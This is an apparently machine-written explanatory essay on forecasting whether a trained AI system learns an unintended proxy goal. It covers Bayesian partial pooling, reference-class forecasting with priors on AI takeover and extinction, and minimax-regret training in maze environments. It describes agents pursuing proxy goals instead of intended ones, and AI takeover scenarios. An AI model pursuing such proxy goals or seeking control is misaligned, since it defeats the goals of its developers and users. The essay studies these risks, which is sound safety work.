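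This is a weighted average of the environment's own share and the population mean φ. Statisticians call the pull towards the mean *shrinkage*. The two have equal weight when nⱼ = κ. The more runs an environment has, the closer its estimate is to its own share, and an environment with no runs gets φ. Laplace's rule sets κ to two in advance, whereas here the differences among the environments determine it.

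The Stan tutorial illustrates this with 18 baseball players who each had 45 attempts to hit the ball early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente hit 18, or 40%. Complete pooling gave an estimate of 27% for every player, while partial pooling with the beta model gave 32% for Clemente. He hit 35% over the rest of the season, which is closer to 32% than to 40% or 27%. Max Alvis, who had the lowest early average at 16%, had a partially pooled estimate of 22% and hit 20% over the rest of the season.

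Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but it can worsen the estimate for a truly unusual case, as it did for Clemente. He really was better than most of the others, and the model moved his estimate too far towards theirs. The log-odds version moved it further still, to 29%. A new AI training setup may also be unusual in this way.

Partial pooling also keeps one large case from dominating the estimate. *Implementation of a hierarchical model*, a page from the course BE/BI 103 b, uses six experiments, three of them invented. Five have between 34 and 54 trials, and the sixth has 660. Merging all the trials gives a rate of about 20%, close to the large experiment's own 17%, although the six observed rates average 27%. Merging would likewise let the thousand agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in one simplified maze dominate the other cases.

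### The six environments in full

The six invented environments have 10, 9, 2, 0, 5 and 10 proxy outcomes in ten runs each. Complete pooling gives a rate of 0.60, with an exact binomial 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.72.

The beta-binomial model needs values for φ and κ. A simple way to get them is to match the mean and variance of the population to those of the data (the *method of moments*). The mean of the six shares is 0.60, so φ = 0.60. Their variance is 0.188, but part of that is chance. For an environment with observed share p in n runs, an unbiased estimate of the chance variance is p(1 − p)/(n − 1). This comes to 0.010 for B, 0.018 for C, 0.028 for E and zero for the other three, with an average of 0.009. Subtracting it leaves

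$$0.188-0.009=0.179$$

as the variance of the true rates. Putting this into the variance formula for the beta distribution gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.60\times0.40}{0.179}-1\approx0.34,$$

and so κφ ≈ 0.21 and κ(1 − φ) ≈ 0.14. The fitted population is Beta(0.21, 0.14).

This distribution is strongly U-shaped, with about 22% of its weight on rates below 0.05 and about 41% on rates above 0.95. Its middle half runs from about 0.08 to above 0.99, and a 95% interval for the rate in a seventh environment covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The predictive probability for one run there is 0.60, the mean of the distribution. Complete pooling gives the same 0.60 for that run, but it implies that the seventh environment's rate is known to within about 13 percentage points.

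The next table compares the predictions for one further run. The column for complete pooling applies Laplace's rule to all 60 runs together, and the column for no pooling applies it to each environment separately.

| Environment (invented) | Proxy goals in 10 runs | Complete pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 10 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| B | 9 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
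| C | 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| E | 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A seventh, with no runs yet | – | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Partial pooling pulls D towards the average of 0.60, yet its estimate of 0.02 is lower than the 0.08 from no pooling. With κ = 0.34, the population counts for only about 3% of the estimate, so it raises D only slightly above its observed share of zero. The no-pooling estimate is higher because it uses Laplace's rule, which adds two imaginary cases, while the fitted population adds about a third of one. The other environments mainly contribute the information that extreme rates are common, which makes it easier to take D's zero out of ten at face value.

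Because κ is small, a single run in the seventh environment gets three times as much weight as the population mean estimated from the other 60 runs. Suppose a developer trains one system there and establishes its goal. If the goal is a proxy, the probability that a second run produces a proxy rises from 0.60 to (0.21 + 1)/(0.34 + 1), or 0.90. If it isn't, the probability falls to 0.21/1.34, or about 0.15.

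The six counts are clear evidence that the rates differ between environments, but only weak evidence that their distribution is U-shaped. They are about eight million times as probable under Beta(0.21, 0.14) as under a shared rate of 0.60, but less than five times as probable as under a population in which every rate is equally common. The method of moments also treats its estimates of φ and κ as exact. A full Bayesian analysis puts priors on φ and κ and averages over the uncertainty, but with so few environments the choice of those priors matters.

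Default settings from another field may not suit this problem. The Stan tutorial restricts κ to values above 1, which it calls a conservative choice for baseball players, who differ little in ability. The same restriction would exclude the best-fitting value for the six environments.

The log-odds version can match the same mean and variance with μ of about 1.6 and τ of about 6. A setup one standard deviation below μ then has a proxy rate of about 1%, and a setup one standard deviation above μ has a rate of about 99.95%. Much of a τ this large reflects differences between rates like 99% and 99.99%, which are hard to distinguish with ten runs.

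### More runs or more environments

In the beta-binomial model, the correlation between two runs in the same environment is ρ = 1/(κ + 1), which is 0.74 for the fitted population. With J environments and n runs in each, the data tell us as much about the population mean as

$$\frac{Jn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs would. For the six environments this *effective sample size* is 7.8, not 60.

Raising the number of runs per environment from 10 to 100 costs ten times as much but increases the effective sample size only from 7.8 to 8.0, and no number of runs can raise it above J/ρ, or about 8.1. Spending the same money on ten runs in each of 60 environments raises the effective sample size to 78 and cuts the standard error of the average from 18 percentage points to about 6. Adding environments, unlike adding runs in the same six, also gives more information about the shape of the population.

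Extra runs make the estimated rate in an existing environment more precise. E's rate is around one half, so ten runs leave a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a hundred runs would reduce that to 5. This precision does not carry over to a different environment.

Repeating an experiment many times in one setting can reveal little about another. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods for estimating a network's uncertainty on 50 random samples of the data for each combination of data set and training size, then fitted a hierarchical model. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, with 50 training examples, the posterior probability that a method called Monte Carlo dropout was better than another called deep ensembles was 1.000. With 200 examples from the same data set, the probability was 0.019,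 reversing the ranking.

### Eight schools and the nuclear plants

The textbook example of a hierarchical model is Rubin's analysis of eight schools in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981). Each school had run a randomized experiment on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Rubin used the results from all eight to improve the estimate for each school, including the one with the largest observed effect. The largest of several noisy results is usually partly luck, so it needs the most correction. Statisticians still use the example to check new methods. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) used it as the simplest of three tests, which also included a four-level model of British bird counts.

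Nuclear engineers had a problem closer to that of estimating AI goals. Serious failures are rare, each plant has a short record, and the plants differ in design and upkeep. An engineer who needs the failure rate of a pump in one plant may have no recorded failures there. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, applied Bayes' theorem twice. The first step turns experience across plants into a "generic" distribution of failure rates. The second uses that distribution as the prior for a particular machine and updates it on that machine's record.

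A report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the statistical model behind this kind of analysis. The failure rate varies among similar components according to a distribution that is usually unknown. For a given rate, the number of failures in a period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. This model has the same two-level structure, but it counts failures over time instead of proxy outcomes over runs. For goals, the first stage would use the documented cases to estimate how proxy rates vary across training setups, and the second would update that estimate using tests of systems from the new setup.

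Two-stage models became standard practice for plant data, including in the German ZEDB project and the Swedish T-Book, according to a review by Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2005). They also found that the estimated failure rate at the plant of interest is sensitive to the *hyperprior*, the prior on the parameters of the population. The method therefore has a long record in a safety-critical industry, but it has the same weakness there as in the six environments. The nuclear engineers also had data that most published AI cases lack. They knew how many failures each plant had recorded and over how many hours of operation, so they could distinguish bad luck at a plant from a truly high failure rate.

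### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

No published analysis in this literature applies a hierarchical model to the goals of trained systems, but such models have become common in measuring what AI systems can do. Evaluation data are naturally nested, with repeated answers within questions and questions within benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework for such data from the UK AI Security Institute, motivated partly by the expense of testing the most advanced systems.

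Researchers disagree about how much information to share between groups. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses no pooling and gives every prompt its own independent beta prior. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) sorts prompts into clusters of similar meaning, assumes one success rate within each cluster and keeps the clusters separate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses partial pooling for subdomains of the same domain but treats different domains as independent. Each choice implies a view of which groups are similar enough to inform one another. An analyst of goal outcomes would have to decide whether, say, maze games and language models are similar enough.

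*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. With only five tasks, it is the setting most like the documented cases in the number and variety of its groups. The researchers fitted one set of models with a separate effect for each task and another with partial pooling across tasks. Using cross-validation, which scores a model on observations held out from the fit, they selected a pooled model that also allowed for each participant's skill. This mildly supports pooling a few dissimilar cases, but the trial had repeated outcomes for each task because many participants attempted them.

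The width of an interval depends on the quantity it estimates. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, fitted a beta-binomial model to 16 image models on a suite of 19 tasks. They lacked the individual answers, so they simulated them to match the published accuracies. For the best model, with an average accuracy of 68.0%, the hierarchical model gave an interval of 67.7% to 68.2%. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test items, gave 67.8% to 68.1%. (Both are 83.4% intervals, a level that makes overlaps between models easier to interpret.) The intervals are narrow because each task has between 711 and 73,728 test images, and because they estimate the average over these 19 tasks. They don't measure the uncertainty about the model's accuracy on a new task.

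Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, account for the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks. They fitted mixtures of beta distributions, which can have several peaks, to 104 combinations of model and benchmark. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems and five attempts at each, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. For all 20 models and all three measures, the interval contained the reference value from 80 attempts.

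One of those measures is the probability that a system succeeds in all of k attempts at a problem, which has the same form as the probability that ten retrained systems all acquire the intended goal. Averaging the observed shares overestimates it. With five attempts per task and k = 60, the mixture cut the average error over this measure and a related one from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one set of 30 tasks. On a set of 3,600 questions, it cut the error from 13.7 to 1.4 points. The larger reduction on the larger set fits the expectation that more groups help, although the sets also differed in models and question difficulty.

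A strong prior can produce a precise answer that depends little on the data. In a simulated comparison of two language models, Longjohn and colleagues gave the first model 100 correct answers out of 200 on a small task and the second 115, with identical scores on two large tasks. The bootstrap interval for the difference included zero, while the hierarchical interval excluded it, correctly indicating that the second model was better. But the priors were equivalent to about 4,000 imaginary answers for each model, with an expected accuracy of 50% for the first and 52.5% for the second, so they already favoured the second model. Anyone who set such a prior for goal outcomes would need independent grounds for it.

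In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a prior learned from old evaluations. From 11,251 public records containing about 17.7 million answers, they computed an average success rate for each of 301 models, plus a global average for models without usable records. They used these averages as the means of beta priors for new pairings of a system with a benchmark. They fixed κ at 2, so the whole public record counted for two observations. The program then received between 0 and 31 outcomes from the new pairing and predicted the rest.

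Across 79 public pairings and eight random splits of the items, the error fell from 0.253 with no outcomes from the new pairing to 0.174 with 31. Error here is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the learned prior did slightly worse than that when no outcomes from the new pairing were available. Averaged over all sample sizes, the learned prior scored 0.2003, compared with 0.1996 for the same method with every prior mean set to one half. Giving the old records the weight of 32 observations raised the error to 0.229.

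These results don't show that old cases are useless. For 46 of the 79 pairings, the researchers had to fall back on the global average, which was 0.507 over the full set of records, nearly a coin flip. They also developed the method on these same pairings, so the choice of κ = 2 isn't independent evidence. Still, millions of answers from other benchmarks were little help in choosing a starting estimate for a new one, and a few direct observations soon outweighed them. The six environments have an even smaller κ, which also suggests that other cases are a weak guide to a new one.

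### When each case has one outcome

Everything so far relied on having several runs per environment. Most published cases of goal misgeneralization report one overall outcome. For a single run in environment j, the probability of a proxy goal, averaged over the unknown rate θⱼ, is just the population mean φ. If s of J cases end in a proxy goal, the likelihood is

$$\varphi^{s}(1-\varphi)^{J-s}.$$

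The concentration κ has dropped out, so one outcome per case gives no information about the spread between cases, however many cases there are. With a uniform prior on φ, the predictive probability after nine proxy outcomes in nine cases is 10/11, as under Laplace's rule.

Two invented populations illustrate the problem. In the first, every setup produces a proxy goal in 90% of runs, while in the second, nine setups in ten always produce one and the tenth never does. If nine cases each report one outcome, the chance that all nine show a proxy is 0.9⁹, or 39%, in both populations. If each case instead reported ten proxy outcomes in ten runs, the chance would still be 39% in the second population but only 0.9⁹⁰, or about 0.008%, in the first, so the data would favour the second by about 5,000 to 1. For Maze II at least, Langosco's group used several random seeds but did not report these counts.

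Given a single outcome from each of nine cases, statistical software will still return an estimate of κ or τ, but that estimate comes from the prior, not the cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a stricter toolkit for small evaluations, which reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The missing spread matters once a developer learns the goal of the first system in a new setup and trains another. Suppose φ is 0.9 and the first system has the intended goal. The probability that a second system from the same setup has a proxy goal is then κφ/(κ + 1). This is still 90% if all setups share one rate, 45% if κ is 1, and zero if systems from the same setup always have the same kind of goal.

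## Starting from reference classes and adjusting

With one outcome per case, a statistical model can't estimate how much the nine documented cases should count towards a prediction about a new system, so a person has to judge. *Reference-class forecasting* constrains that judgement. The forecaster finds past events of the same kind as the one in question (the *reference class*), looks up how they turned out, places the new event in that distribution, and departs from it only for stated reasons. The class need not be the nine cases, or even consist of AI systems. Allowing other kinds of cases gives the forecaster more evidence, but also more to argue about.

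### The outside view

*Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, an excerpt from one of the psychologist's books, describes how he came upon the idea. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from that stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

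Fox had known this history, but his guess a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman calls a forecast from the details of the project the *inside view*, and a forecast from the record of similar projects the *outside view*. His team had extrapolated from early chapters that were easier than the rest, and nobody could have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. The other teams must have had troubles too, and their completion times already included the resulting delays.

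Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to see their problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past, which leaves them too optimistic. If someone applies the inside and outside views with equal skill, they write, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

The textbook is poor evidence for this, and Kahneman admits that the forecast's accuracy was "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen class indicates roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster then adjusts from the class average. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the average for women there, and guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

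### Flyvbjerg's procedure for construction budgets

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turns the outside view into a three-step procedure. The planner chooses a class of completed projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, and compares the new project with that distribution. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method for large transport schemes in 2004. It sorted projects into categories such as roads and rail, after statistical tests indicated that the risk of overspending was similar within each.

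The class for roads held 172 completed projects, and in 80% of them the overrun was 32% or less. A planner who estimates £100 million for a motorway and wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore ask for £132 million. For a 50% chance, the planner should add 15% and ask for £115 million. Rail projects had larger overruns, so the additions are 57% for an 80% chance and 40% for a 50% chance.

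The engineering firm Ove Arup used these figures in October 2004 to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Based on the rail figures, the budget needed to be £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. The rules allowed a smaller addition if the promoters could show strong evidence of better risk control, but Arup found their justification weak.

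Flyvbjerg permits a smaller addition only if managers can show that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the projects in the class. This rule matters as much as the distribution, because without it every planner could argue that their own project was exceptional. He concedes that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies with few precedents, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record.

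The second step of the procedure is difficult for AI goals because nobody has a file of 172 training setups with a known goal for each system. The road projects were in the file because they had been finished, whereas most of the nine goal cases are on record because something went wrong.

### How much comparison classes improve forecasts

Transport planning provides plenty of evidence that forecasts based on the inside view go wrong. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over 70 years of data. These figures establish the bias, but testing whether reference classes correct it would require comparing forecasts made with them to forecasts made without them.

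Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) come closer to such a test in *Developing expert political judgment*. They ran experiments within four yearly forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions about political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in using comparison classes and base rates. The training also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and recognising common biases.

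In the first year, the 119 forecasters with this training had Brier scores 10% better than the 152 forecasters without training. The advantage was 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These gains are large for an hour's instruction, but the module taught several things at once. A third group of 113 people in the first year learned to question their assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases. They improved by 11%, so careful thought about the details of a question helped about as much as the training in base rates.

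In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked the trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used in explaining each forecast, and collected 6,714 explanations. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly associated with better scores. The scores accounted for question difficulty, but forecasters chose for themselves which principles to tick, so the association may only mean that better forecasters used comparison classes more often.

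Both fields have many completed events to draw on, and the tournament forecasters learned most of their results within months. But in the closest test on AI systems, by Ergun and colleagues, a model's past success rates were no better as a starting point than one half.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the fullest attempt to apply the method to advanced AI, though it is about catastrophe rather than goals. He asks how likely an AI system more capable than humans is to cause human extinction or take over resources that humans now control. Nothing like this has ever happened, so he looks for reference classes that the event would at least loosely fit. The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years.

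| Reference class | What the estimates measure | Range | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction from asteroids, pandemics and the like | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance of extinction from an invention that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
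| Current AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

Freitas-Groff's overall priors for human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold range. The average over the classes is about 4% or 0.03%, depending on the kind of average. He calls the exercise rough, and some of the figures need checking. The geometric mean for current AI systems is higher than the largest estimate in its class, which is impossible for an average. For newly capable species, a later part of the document gives 8.24% and 0.907%, which differ from the figures in the table.

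Depending on which species the class includes, the same historical fact can give estimates that differ by a factor of about 450. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, so the estimate is 50% if humans are the only relevant precedent. But perhaps the class should contain all eight species of great ape. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25%. If the class is all 450 or so species of primate, the estimate falls to 0.11%.

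The class of earlier inventions has a similar problem. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the estimates are above zero only because of the Jeffreys prior. With n inventions in the class, the estimate is 1/(2 + 2n). About 7 inventions give the top of the range and about 81 give the bottom, so the estimate depends on how many past inventions would have looked threatening at the time.

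### Why the two averages disagree

An analyst with several estimates pᵢ and weights wᵢ that sum to one can take the arithmetic mean, which is simply

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

Freitas-Groff also reports a geometric mean, which he calculates on the odds, following advice that Sevilla published in 2021:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the log-odds. With equal weights, the three megafauna estimates of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% have an arithmetic mean of 18.8%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 4.0%. Adding a fourth estimate of one in a million lowers the arithmetic mean only to 14.1%, but lowers the geometric result to 0.29%. If the fourth estimate is one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean is still 14.1%, but the geometric result is 0.05%.

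The largest estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single extremely small one can bring the geometric mean close to zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean exactly zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value before calculating it. Estimates in the species class range from zero to 67%, so their arithmetic and geometric means are far apart. The estimates for earlier inventions all lie within a factor of about ten, and their means differ much less.

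The rules of probability require the arithmetic mean when someone thinks that one of the classes is right but doesn't know which, and weights each class by its probability of being right. For example, someone who gives a one-in-three chance to humans being the only proper precedent, and whose estimate is 50% if they are, cannot consistently hold an overall probability below about 17%.

The geometric mean is a sensible compromise if you regard every estimate as a noisy reading of the same quantity, with errors that are symmetrical in log-odds. But it gives very small estimates a great deal of influence. Using it assumes that whoever estimated one in a billion could distinguish that from one in a million, and few people can do that for events without precedent.

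Humans, apes and primates seem to me to be competing candidates for the right reference class, so the arithmetic mean suits them better. But the mean is only as good as its weights. Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, lowers them where two estimates are largely redundant, and raises them where he finds the case for a class strong enough. These steps are reasonable, but the resulting weights don't obviously match the probability that each class is the right one.

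### A prior over goals from three classes

The same steps can give a prior over goal outcomes. Suppose a developer has trained a new system and considers three reference classes relevant. The figures in the table are invented.

| Reference class (invented) | Weight | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases of goal misgeneralization | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
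| The developer's own earlier systems | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Other developers' systems with the same architecture | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The probability of a proxy goal is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.38. The weighted geometric means of the outcomes, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12, which is nearly the same result. The choice of average matters little here because no outcome has a probability close to zero in any of the classes. The weights matter a good deal, since giving the published cases 0.6 and the other two classes 0.2 each raises the arithmetic mean for a proxy goal from 0.38 to 0.60.

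The next step is to adjust for what the developer knows about this particular system. Freitas-Groff recommends using odds ratios. The forecaster estimates how many times as often a feature occurs in setups that end in one outcome as in setups that end in another, then multiplies the odds of the first outcome over the second by that ratio.

Suppose the intended goal and its most likely proxy called for different behaviour in part of the training. The developer judges this feature four times as common among setups that end in the intended goal as among those that end in a proxy. They judge it equally common among setups that end in the intended goal and those that end in something else. Before the adjustment, the odds of a proxy against the intended goal are 0.38 to 0.52, or about 0.73. Dividing by four gives 0.18. After rescaling all three outcomes, the intended goal has a probability of 73%,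 a proxy 13% and something else 14%.

Suppose also that the people who scored the system's work could seldom check it properly, and that this is twice as common when the system learns a proxy as when either of the other outcomes occurs. This doubles the odds of a proxy and changes the three probabilities to 64%, 23% and 12%. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among setups with the same goal outcome, each feature is equally common whether or not the other is present. If developers who vary their training also tend to check the scores carefully, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice.

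Dividing by four can also double count the benefit of varied training. If the developer's earlier systems had varied training too, their 20% proxy rate already includes that benefit. The adjustment should cover only the difference between the new system and the typical member of the class, which is hard to judge for a weighted mixture of three classes.

### Objections to the outside view

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objects that people use the outside view to end discussions. According to research, base rates beat intuition even when the base rates feel wrong, so someone who has picked a reference class can dismiss every objection as an unreliable intuition. Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start the conversation instead of ending it.

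This is a good reply if people actually adjust. Flyvbjerg is right to be strict about adjustments, because promoters compete for public money and gain from flattering forecasts. But the details of a trained system can deserve far more weight than those of a road budget. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins in the training levels made a large difference. A forecaster who ignored those levels because the reference class was "game-playing agents" would have missed the most useful fact available.

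A second complaint is about what critics call "reference-class tennis", in which one side cites the fate of other species, the other cites the harmless record of past inventions, and the argument ends up where it would have been without any classes. Freitas-Groff finds this informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range, and the exercise shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. In the invented example, a critic who accepts only the published cases gets 80% for a proxy goal, and one who accepts only the developer's own systems gets 20%. They can at least see that they disagree about the weights. But the classes don't settle that disagreement, and a forecaster with a firm opinion can choose weights to match it.

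The term "outside view" is also ambiguous. Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that its meaning has expanded too far and that people should use more precise words, as the Alignment Forum notes in its entry on the subject. Someone who extends a trend line, defers to a panel of experts or distrusts any strange-sounding conclusion may claim to be taking the outside view. The record of 172 roads supports using the distribution of outcomes in a large class of similar, completed projects, but it doesn't support any of those other habits.

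*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert's forecast may rest on base rates, a theory of the technology or a general feeling that change is slow, so this result doesn't show that base rates failed. It is still a warning about reference classes made up of past years, which give forecasts that are too low when progress speeds up. For forecasts of a system's goal, even the direction of the error is unclear, because more capable systems could acquire proxy goals more or less often than the small agents of 2021 and 2022 did.

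## Predicting the goal from the training process instead of a tally

The methods so far start from how earlier systems turned out and use the new system's training only as a correction, if at all. Some researchers start from the training instead. They expect a system to learn a proxy goal when the proxy seldom conflicts with the intended goal during training, or when the proxy is easier to learn. Someone who could measure how often the two goals conflict and how easily each is learned would have little use for a tally of other systems, just as someone who has measured the bias of a loaded die has little use for records of other dice.

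CoinRun is good evidence for this view, since placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the outcome. Langosco's group also adapted several of its games so that the goals never conflicted during training. Proxy goals in those games are unsurprising, and they give little indication of what happens when the goals do conflict during training.

### Levels that separate the goals

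*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines such conflicts exactly. A *level* is one layout of an environment, such as a maze with cheese in a particular place. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

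Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest path achieves both goals, so the mouse can't learn from that level which one the designers meant. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that seeks the corner can sit there and earn nothing. The definition requires only that *some* policy that is best for the proxy do badly on the intended goal. A level where walls cut off the corner meets it, because every policy is then equally good for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese.

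Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share afterwards, and scale returns to run from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The researchers prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC after training.

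A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the highest average loss allowed in training is 0.02, the policy passes. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than half of the possible return on each, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

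Similar arithmetic gives a limit in the other direction. A policy that loses more than C on every distinguishing level has an average training loss of more than αC, so training can't stop at that policy once αC reaches ε. With ε = 0.02 and C = 0.5, that happens at α = 4%. Between 2% and 4%, whether training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy depends on how much the policy loses on each distinguishing level. Above 4%, training could still stop at a policy that pursues the proxy in only some of those levels.

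The theorem shows that a proxy goal is possible but doesn't show that it is probable. The researchers say they do not model which of the acceptable policies a learner tends to find, so the proxy rate below the threshold could be anything from 0 to 1. A developer also can't look up ε before training, although longer training should reduce it.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, so rare levels have little influence. *Minimax-regret* training concentrates on the levels with the highest *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary picks levels to maximise regret, and the learner tries to minimise that maximum.

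The researchers prove that if the learner's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its policy is within ε of the best return for any later mix of the same levels. A policy that can observe which level it is in could in principle have zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible worst case is zero and the trained policy's worst case is at most ε. Its average regret over any mix of levels cannot exceed that.

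This guarantee has demanding conditions. The adversary must be able to find the distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. The bound also weakens if the policy cannot observe everything relevant about the level. It also matters that the adversary's objective is based on regret rather than return. When the researchers set the adversary to minimise return, it filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

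### How rare the conflicts can be

The researchers then trained agents in three simple mazes, with α set to 0%, 100%, and values from 0.001% to 10%. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy was to go to the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy was to reach a dish that usually lay under the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the proxy was to collect too many keys. They tested each agent on 256 levels from a generator that produced mostly distinguishing levels.

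With ordinary training, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

Longer training in Cheese on a Dish helped somewhat. At α = 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the proxy goal after 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not make ordinary training as reliable as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

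Regret-based training generally worked with much rarer conflicts. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked below that. The most advanced version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero α the researchers tried, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. In Keys and Chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts. Agents rarely opened many chests by chance, so the estimates were poor and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

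These results are a better basis for a prior than a list of failures, because the researchers chose the values of α in advance and reported successes as well as failures. They trained eight agents per setting in Cheese in the Corner and three per setting in the longer runs on Cheese on a Dish, but they report average returns rather than the number of agents with each goal. A middling average could mean that half the agents sought the cheese, or that every agent found it in half the mazes. Maps of individual agents' performance in Cheese in the Corner show "blind spots", positions where an otherwise successful agent missed the cheese.

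The share of distinguishing levels isn't enough to predict the outcome either. The agents received each maze as a stack of grids, with one grid for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low α. Adding grids made agents much more likely to learn the proxy goal under ordinary training, although the levels and the reward stayed the same.

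### What the learner finds easy

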